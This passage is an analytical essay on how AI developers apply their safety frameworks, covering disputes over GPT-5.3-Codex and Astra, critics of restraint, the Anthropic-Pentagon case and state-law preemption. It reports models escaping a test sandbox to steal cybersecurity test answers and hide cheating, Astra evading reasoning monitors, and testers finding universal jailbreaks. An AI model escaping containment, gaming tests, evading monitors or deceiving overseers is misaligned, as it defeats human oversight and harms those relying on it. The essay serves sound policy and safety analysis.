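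Even when a threshold is precise, developers can dispute which models it covers. xAI's August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' policies. xAI justified the release by saying that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. It is hard to see why dishonesty would matter less in a model that writes and runs code, and a numerical limit does little to constrain a company that can exempt a model by describing its purpose.

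### The choice of test

Companies can rarely test for a dangerous ability directly, so they test for something related to it, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they choose. One example is OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test used as substitutes for measuring this ability directly: hacking puzzles, attacks on flawed web applications, and attacks on simulated networks.

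In the simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, in 8. Four of the scenarios were new, and GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four. On the other eleven, it would have scored 73% instead of 53%. OpenAI had a good reason to add the new scenarios, because they cover skills that the older ones tested less, such as evading defences. But if a developer makes a test harder and keeps the same pass mark, a model needs more ability than before to trigger the safeguards.

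Irregular, an outside security lab, tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them. A company that wanted a lower risk classification could have cited that result, but OpenAI relied on its own tests and treated the model as High.

Weak testing can also hide a model's abilities. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a model trained for long tasks that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI discovered them during limited internal use and paused access. Outsiders know about both gaps only because the companies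 disclosed them.

### An unclear result

When tests can neither confirm nor rule out a dangerous ability, the burden of proof determines whether a developer treats the threshold as reached. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its High threshold in cybersecurity, but treated the model as High because it could not rule this out.

Anthropic made the opposite call that month about a different threshold, determining that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its level for automating AI research. It conceded that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Had the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed to identify the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had addressed them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for models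 clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The doubtful call therefore weakened safety less than it might have, because that promise applied whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote of "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, since crossing some thresholds would have meant a commercially devastating slowdown (quoted in Gallagher). He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls about capabilities. His account of the pressure is credible because it reflects badly on rules he helped write, but his view of the calls is harder to check.

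### What counts as a release

Developers usually attach testing duties to a model's release or deployment, so what counts as either can determine whether a duty applies yet. In March 2025, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users as an "experimental" model but did not publish its model card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, until weeks later. In the meantime, users could do much the same things with the model as they could after its formal launch.

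A similar question arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety tests.

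A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. This is plausible but unproven, and some of the gain could have come from the extra reasoning that Deep Think allows. Either way, Google's commitment as worded depends on how much performance improves, not on which model produced the gain.

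A model can also do harm before its developer has released it, even internally, as the Hugging Face breach showed in July 2026. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

### Whether the safeguards suffice

Anthropic's level 3 security standard covers the theft of a model's weights. Until May 2025, it explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. In version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May, Anthropic extended the exclusion to any insider who is either sophisticated or state-compromised. The measures therefore no longer have to stop a highly skilled employee who steals the weights for a criminal gang, or a less skilled one who steals them for a foreign government.

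Anthropic called this a minor revision and put its level 3 safeguards into operation later that month. The change has some justification, because it is very hard to defend against skilled people who already have legitimate access, and Anthropic announced the new scope openly. But Anthropic kept the standard's name while reducing the range of attackers it covered, just before the standard took effect. By then Anthropic probably knew better than ever which parts it could not meet, and it had the most to gain from removing them.

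OpenAI had to judge GPT-5.3-Codex's protections after testers had defeated them. In 1,375 hours of searching, expert testers found six complete and fourteen partial universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's protections on many different requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, it obtained prohibited answers to about 78% of the requests in a test set.

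OpenAI nevertheless concluded that it had sufficiently minimised the risk. It reasoned that jailbreaks would be hard to find, that its monitoring could still catch people who used them, and that it could quickly fix any jailbreaks that became public. Under the rule Anthropic adopted in 2023, which allowed a release only if the experts failed, results like these would probably have blocked the model's release.

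OpenAI had never promised anything so strict. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, argued that the framework was not much of a commitment because the company generally did not specify how much assurance its safeguards had to provide. The criticism is fair, because if a company has not decided beforehand which test results would be unacceptable, critics can't use the results to show that it broke its word.

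### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to guard against cyber risks from misalignment, where a model deceives its developers or works against them, as well as from misuse. It requires safeguards against misalignment when a model has High cybersecurity capability and is in large-scale use inside the company. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to which this requirement could apply. OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model, but acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way that a formal report on such safeguards would require.

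The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its safety framework and so had violated SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Five days after the system card came out, Nolan (2026) reported the allegation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI had already defended itself in the card, writing that it had recently realised its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It also said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. A spokesperson told Nolan that substitute tests and internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, supported this conclusion,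 and that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

The framework's text gives OpenAI some support. Its table lists risks in one column and safeguards in another, and the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the risk column. OpenAI chooses safeguards by first identifying how harm could occur, so requiring a safeguard against a harm the model could not cause would make little sense.

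But the safeguards column contains no such condition, and the forum post had noted ten months earlier, before anyone had a stake in the dispute, that only cyber capability triggered the misalignment safeguards. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims it could make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. On that reading, OpenAI could have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, but only in a safeguards report, with evidence. By treating autonomy as a precondition, it avoided having to produce the report. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler rejected the claim of ambiguity. OpenAI may have intended the meaning it now gives the framework, but the published text seems to support that meaning less well.

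The evidence about autonomy was also thin, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for it. In the same card, OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested improved long-horizon autonomy, and reported that US government testers had seen the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous tasks. This evidence makes it hard to justify confidently ruling out that GPT-5.3-Codex could have completed a serious attack on its own, though it doesn't prove that the model could have done so.

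OpenAI thus handled uncertainty in opposite ways in the same document. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it could not measure autonomy properly. The assumption about cyber capability brought in safeguards against misuse that the company had spent months preparing, while a cautious assumption about autonomy would have required safeguards that were not ready. This is what one would expect if the difficulty of putting safeguards in place had influenced the judgement, although it does not prove bad faith.

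No authority publicly settled the question at the time. California's attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to word future versions of the framework more clearly, and in May it published a separate document explaining how its practices align with the California and EU laws.

The argument resumed after the Hugging Face breach in July. Two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a test environment and stolen the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that they operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had warned of nearly the same danger in its own table, saying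 that a model able to bypass sandboxes and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track all other risks. The breach shows that the risk behind the disputed requirement was real and only five months away, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, because it involved later models.

### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

The breach also raised the question of whether OpenAI had passed its highest threshold. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards.

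Calvin thought one of the two models involved in the breach seemed to qualify as Critical, and Johnston agreed on a plain reading. But Johnston saw room for dispute, because it was unclear whether the attack had used the most severe kinds of flaw. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this. It later described another model, Astra, as the first it had designated Critical, which implies that it had not given either model in the breach that designation.

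OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and described the finished model in its *Safety overview* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks, including some for Astra, and held back its largest planned run for longer |
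| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused work on it that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported that the largest run was still on hold and that it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

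A threshold did stop some work when OpenAI paused activities on 7 August because of a finding under its own framework, before it was sure of the finding. The pause is the clearest counterexample to the idea that developers always resolve doubt in their own favour. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

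The longer hold on the large training run, which was for future versions of Astra, is weaker evidence because OpenAI imposed it partly in response to the breach and lifted it four days before rating Astra Critical. OpenAI also linked the two-week pause to the breach, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, connected the slowdown to a model's escape from its sandbox. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports another pause, the second in three months, which also followed an incident. Accidents seem to have slowed OpenAI at least as much as its threshold did.

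Whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development" is debatable. It stopped only the Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements and continued the rest. The wording of the promise supports OpenAI's case, because it requires a halt only until the company has "specified" the standards for Critical safeguards, which a company can do quickly. OpenAI also made a stricter promise, that safeguards would sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but OpenAI itself decides whether they do.

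OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It announced a revision only two weeks before it gave Astra that rating. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation that it thought every advanced training run should require.

The decision to release Astra also required a judgement about safeguards. OpenAI relied partly on monitoring the model's visible reasoning, but disclosed that Astra could control that reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Other evidence favoured release. OpenAI built a test based on the breach in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so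 in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The company also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. A reasonable person could have approved the release on this evidence, but having already delayed the model for weeks might have made approval easier for people at OpenAI.

### When clarification empties a rule

Some reinterpretation is routine. It does little harm if it settles a question that will come up again and if some realistic result would still force the company to act. Anthropic's choice between two meanings of faster progress meets both criteria. OpenAI's reading of its cyber rule could meet them too, since "High cyber capability plus long-range autonomy" is a clear enough condition if autonomy can be measured. Until OpenAI has a robust test for autonomy, though, the condition's main effect is to exempt the company from its own rule.

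The timing of OpenAI's interpretation also matters, because OpenAI published it in the system card of the model it exempted. The same words would have looked like careful drafting if OpenAI had published them in 2025, when it wrote the table.

Companies also change rules to fit what they have already done. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the lapse, explained that the extra days had improved the tests, and extended the interval to six months. Rushed tests are a real problem, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting itself, but a short grace period would have covered a three-day overrun.

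The damage from repeated reinterpretation is hard to see in any single case. Suppose a company adds one sensible condition each time a model nears a threshold. First the model must be autonomous, then it must also succeed against active defences, and then it must do so cheaply. If half of all dangerous models met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in eight would meet all three. The threshold would then miss most of the models it was meant to catch, even though each addition might have survived scrutiny. The permanent applicatory contestation that Zimmermann and colleagues warned about could work this way in practice, and Zhu's count of textual revisions would not detect it if the company never changed the text.

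Treating every unclear result as a crossed threshold is also dangerous, because a company with poor tests will then impose expensive safeguards on harmless models. It may decide that the safeguards are unreasonable and weaken them, as Anthropic did with its duty to pause. Better tests would reduce both dangers, which is one reason to judge a company partly by how hard it works to improve its tests.

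### Telling uncertainty from self-interest

A company may conclude that a model is below the threshold because its tests are poor, or because it is biased in how it reads good ones. One way to tell which is to look at many unclear cases together. If impartial judges would call half of such cases crossings, an honest company would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding none in ten. If they would call only 10% of them crossings, that chance would be about 35%. A run of favourable decisions therefore means little until outsiders have read the same evidence, ideally without knowing which model it concerns or what the company decided.

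It would also help to compare decisions where caution would barely affect a developer's plans with those where it would disrupt them. Self-interest would push judgments further in the developer's favour when a launch is near or the required safeguards are unfinished, whereas measurement error should not. OpenAI's two assumptions about GPT-5.3-Codex fit the pattern expected from self-interest. Its decision on Astra fits less well, because caution delayed an important model.

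Later events can provide a further check. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it confirmed the rating less than four weeks later, so caution was correct in that case. If a company repeatedly placed models below a threshold and they later proved to be above it, the errors would suggest bias, or at least a failure to fix a faulty test.

The public record can't support these comparisons yet because the known cases are not a fair sample. Watchdogs report the decisions that look bad, and companies publicise the ones that look good. A better record would cover every close call and include any staff objections, along with the tests and pass marks the company set before it saw the results.

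## Outright rejection of the safety norm

Companies that loosened their frameworks or read a threshold narrowly still agreed that a developer should hold back a dangerous model. Some investors and officials disagree or seem to disagree. Many of their statements attack regulation but do not address what a company should do voluntarily, so hostility to "AI safety" does not by itself show that someone rejects the norm.

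### From a manifesto to the White House

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, a month after Anthropic's first scaling policy. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, he wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called preventing an AI that would have saved people "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) reports that he believes free markets are the best way to support technology. An encyclopedia entry, *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, links the essay to effective accelerationism, a loose movement whose supporters want to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible.

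Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) describes Andreessen as averse to regulation "whether official or informal". A company's voluntary promise to pause is informal regulation, and keeping it would slow AI down, so by Andreessen's reasoning it would be wrong to keep it. His position is validity contestation, and he also proposes a replacement norm, a duty to build quickly.

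American officials have been less direct. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government, according to CGTN, China's state broadcaster. Three days later, Trump ordered agencies to undo measures taken under Biden's order that conflicted with American dominance in AI. The revocation ended the legal duty to share test results but left every company's own safety framework in place.

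At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that such conferences were often "too risk-averse". He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025) but by building power plants and chip factories.

The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) presents Vance's speech mainly as an attack on regulation. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* does the same, and praises him for rejecting European-style precaution. Vance mocked the caution behind the norm, but he also said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window". He did not say that a company should release a model its own tests had found dangerous.

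David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, has attacked both safety regulation and Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused the company on X of fear-mongering to get rules written in its favour, and blamed it for a wave of state regulation. In 2026 he tried to stop a federal order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. CGTN, citing Politico and other outlets, reports that he called Trump to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Trump still signed the order in June.

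Opposing even a voluntary scheme goes further than opposing regulation, but Sacks does not seem to mind safety measures that companies control themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that when six companies signed a White House accord on self-policing in September, Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Four arguments with different targets

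Critics of restraint make four main arguments, often together. All four count against safety laws, but not all count against a company's own promise to hold back.

| Argument | Does it also count against a voluntary promise to hold back? |
|---|---|
| Slowing AI costs lives | Yes, but less if one company pauses while others continue |
| Severe risks are speculative | Only against holding back before anyone has shown a danger |
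| Restraint hands the lead to China | Yes, if the pause is long enough to affect the race |
| Safety talk serves incumbents | Hardly, because the company that makes the promise bears the cost |

### Does slowing AI cost lives?

Suppose that better AI would save a million lives a year and that a safety rule delays it by three months (all the numbers here are invented). The delay means that 250,000 people die whom better AI would have saved. It would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed 100 million people by more than a quarter of a percentage point, or the chance of one that killed everyone by more than about 1 in 32,000. But it would not be worthwhile if it only prevented a single disaster with a few thousand deaths, which was the low end of what Anthropic called a catastrophe in 2023.

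Andreessen is therefore right that caution can kill more people than it saves. But he is wrong to say this of "any" deceleration, because that ignores the deaths caution could prevent. A commentary in Fortune (2023) objected when the manifesto came out that AI could also end lives, and questioned whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. The frameworks do not target medical AI as such, but this only partly answers Andreessen, because researchers also use general-purpose models to look for drugs.

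The loss from a real pause would probably be much smaller than in the example. If one company holds back a model, doctors and scientists can still use other companies' models. Anthropic argues that a lone pause does little to reduce risk because competitors carry on. For the same reason, such a pause would do little harm to patients.

Better AI may also do little to get treatments to patients sooner. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) discusses the view that clinical trials limit the pace of medical progress more than drug discovery does. Whether this supports the case for delay depends on how trials limit progress. If trials simply take years, patients still get a drug three months later when it is discovered three months later. But if there are too few trials for the drugs already waiting, finding more drugs sooner saves few lives. In that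 case, someone mainly concerned with preventable deaths would do better to work on faster trials than to oppose safety testing.

### Are the severe risks speculative?

People who have little else in common with Andreessen also doubt the most extreme predictions. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet and objects to treating it as "a separate species". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that panic about rogue machines and utopian hype both misdirect public concern. Sinha wants more effective regulation, so doubting superintelligence need not lead to rejecting safety rules.

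The best reply is that some of the predicted behaviour has now happened. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), the deep learning pioneer described AI agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and that Anthropic's models had manipulated people online.

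These incidents show that models can act against instructions and cause harm outside the laboratory, but not that a model could kill millions of people. It would be unreasonable to wait for direct proof of that. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked investor prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list even remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence.

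Uncertainty about a risk is also a reason to test for it. Someone who thinks the dangers are speculative can consistently support the duties to assess and disclose, and would presumably accept a pause if the tests found something alarming. In Stimmer's terms, that person's disagreement is about facts. Andreessen's position is different because, as he states it, no test result would change it.

### Does restraint hand the lead to China?

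Trump made this argument at the United Nations in September 2026, when he said that whoever wins "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "wins" (quoted in Sinha). The argument depends on the assumptions that the first country to build the most powerful AI will gain a large advantage and that American restraint would slow the United States but not China.

Bengio (2026), in an open letter published by the newsletter Transformer, rejects the argument because neither country, and none of the companies, is prepared to build such systems safely. If the winner can't control what it builds, winning is of little use. This objection is convincing about loss of control but less so about deliberate misuse. A government that could control a very powerful system might use it against other countries, and then it would matter a great deal which government built it first.

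Bengio gives the example of the United States' 1946 offer to place atomic weapons under international control. The plan collapsed within a year because, as he puts it, neither side would step out of the race first. The example supports his view that racing is dangerous, but it also supports those who doubt that China and the United States would slow down together.

A more practical reply is that much of what the norm requires helps the country that is ahead. Protecting a model's weights makes it harder for foreign spies to steal the model. Delaying a model that is good at hacking gives defenders time to repair their systems. Anthropic had held back one such model, Mythos, because it could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. Concern about Mythos led to Trump's June order, which Google's head of public affairs welcomed as a way to give defenders the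 tools they need. The China argument is therefore much stronger against a pause of several years than against a delay of several weeks.

### Does safety talk serve incumbents?

In Paris, Vance warned that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies and that officials should be suspicious when those companies ask for safety rules. Sacks's accusation against Anthropic rests on the same idea. The economic reasoning is sound but incomplete. If a rule costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue can easily absorb the expense, but a start-up with $10 million can't pay it (these figures are also invented).

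Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, for example, applies its strictest requirements only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the Seoul commitments cover only the most advanced models. The large companies have not always asked for stricter rules. The first draft of Trump's June order gave the government up to 90 days of access, and according to CGTN, technology companies pushed to cut that to 14 days.

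The argument that AI companies talk about safety out of self-interest is weakest against voluntary restraint, because a company that holds back a model gives its rivals a chance to take its customers. Anthropic did have some selfish reasons to talk about safety, since its reputation for responsibility attracted recruits, but that doesn't make its claims about safety false.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

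In early 2026 the Trump administration punished Anthropic for a different kind of restraint. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts that August in her order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

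At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that these threats contradicted each other, since the second implied that Anthropic was essential to the country's security.

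Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. Lin struck down one designation on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported regulation.

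The courts also disagreed about the risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government had also cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin pointed out that the agency used the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

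The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the best case for the Pentagon. The institute argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier able to put conditions on vital technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop military contractors from using Claude for non-military work, as Hegseth's ban did.

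The dispute may continue for some time. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

This dispute concerns a separate norm about permitted uses. Anthropic had already supplied Claude to the Pentagon and wanted to continue, and no capability threshold was at issue. A company could follow its safety framework exactly and still sell to the military for every lawful purpose, or it could refuse to help with weapons without having a framework at all.

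The two norms overlap on autonomous weapons, because Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be used safely in them. That objection would no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough, but Anthropic would still object to mass surveillance, largely because of Americans' rights.

The case could still affect the safety norm indirectly. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. If Lin is right about the government's motive, other developers now know that criticising the government over AI safety can be very expensive. If the appeals court is right, they have learned only that the Pentagon may punish a supplier that insists on conditions.

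### Critics who want more than self-regulation

Bengio and some other critics accept that developers should hold back dangerous models but don't trust companies to decide when. In his open letter of 8 October 2026, Bengio urged researchers who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He acknowledges that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, and he does not condemn those who stay. But he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of releasing the next model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Amodei had given speeches very similar to Bengio's at the Security Council, yet in his view neither had done enough about the risks they described.

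Benton's more general reason is that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Some critics conclude that governments must have the final say. Anthony Aguirre, head of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, told reporters that voluntary frameworks "are not enough" and that the government needs the power to block dangerous releases. In October 2026, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and about 400 other scientists called for an international regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

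These critics object to letting a developer choose its own threshold and then judge whether its model has crossed it. They do not contest the validity of the duties to assess, disclose and hold back. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports their objection, since OpenAI in effect judged its own case. OpenAI's pause on Astra and Anthropic's six-week delay count against the claim that companies never restrain themselves. But each company decided how long its delay would last, and these critics want to take that authority away.

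Bengio's advice to leave is harder to assess than his criticism. Leaving may help if a company can't easily replace the people it loses, or if their resignations alarm governments into acting. It may do harm if less careful people take over and nobody is left to argue for a delay.

Bengio also doubts that governments will regulate in time, so he puts much of his hope in LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. He wants some of the departing researchers to work there or at similar organisations. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, and he says there is a plan to raise billions more. According to Basu, OpenAI alone was seeking at least $30 billion from investors that September, about 150 times what the two governments had committed. LawZero might still find a safer method that others could copy, but it is unlikely to catch up with the frontier companies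 by itself.

### A position outside both camps

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree with both the accelerationists and those who mainly want to slow AI down. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations adapt, which they think will be slow. In their view, many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. This assumption leads the executives to promise miracles and the critics to concentrate on slowing the technology.

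They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but don't think preserving the status quo should become a goal in itself. Above all, they want a resilient society that can withstand the harm when someone misuses a model or a model fails. They regard alignment as only one of many defences, partly because they expect very capable models to remain widely available.

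This position makes the duty to hold back less important without rejecting the safety norm. If many people will soon have access to similar models, one developer's restraint mainly gives everyone else time to prepare. The duty to assess becomes more important, because nobody can prepare for abilities they don't know about. Kapoor and colleagues plan to run their own regular tests on long, open-ended tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents.

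The Hugging Face breach shows a limit to relying on resilience. OpenAI had not released one of the models involved, so the rest of society had no chance to prepare for it. Only OpenAI could have prevented the breach by containing the model or stopping the test.

### Who rejects the norm, and why it matters

No frontier developer appears to have openly rejected any of the norm's three parts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all signed the September accord, as did the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that safety is "how trust is earned". Signing a one-page pact is easy, so this is evidence that the companies accept the norm in public but not that they follow it.

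The clearest rejection of the safety norm is a manifesto by Andreessen, an investor, though officials have made the most influential attacks on safety regulation. The manifesto does little direct damage to the norm by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test of stability, because the norm applies to developers and Andreessen is not one.

Investors and officials are attacking the norm, and they can weaken it even if AI companies never attack it themselves. A company that wants to pause has to answer to its investors, and it may hesitate if they think delay is wrong. The White House helped create the companies' safety commitments in 2023, so when its officials ridicule caution, companies have less to fear from breaking those commitments.

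So far, though, officials have not been consistent. Trump signed the June order despite Sacks's warning, and in September, after a series of safety failures, he asked the companies to promise safety controls. This fits the finding that an attack on a norm can fail even when powerful people make it.

The accord also gives opponents of regulation a reason to praise voluntary restraint, because the case for binding laws weakens when companies appear responsible. Sacks can therefore praise it and oppose regulation without contradicting himself. But an official who relies on that argument has little reason to check whether the companies keep their promises.

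## The campaign to override state AI safety laws

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, but California, New York and Illinois have, so opponents of binding rules have put much of their effort into overriding state laws. Their legal tool is preemption, the principle under the US Constitution that a valid federal law overrides any conflicting state law. Congress can also preempt state laws by forbidding states to legislate on a subject.

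State laws matter to the safety norm because they can make voluntary frameworks enforceable. Because of California's SB 53, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, not only of ignoring its own policy. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, OpenAI could keep its framework, but California could no longer penalise the company for not following it.

### Three kinds of preemption

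If one state required developers to report serious safety incidents within 3 days and the other 49 required no reports, Congress could cancel that state's rule without replacing it, replace it with a national rule, or add a national rule and leave the stricter state rule in force.

| Design | New federal rule | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with no replacement | None | Nothing in any state |
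| Uniform federal standard | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days in every state |
| Federal minimum | Report within 15 days | Report within 3 days in the strict state and 15 days elsewhere |

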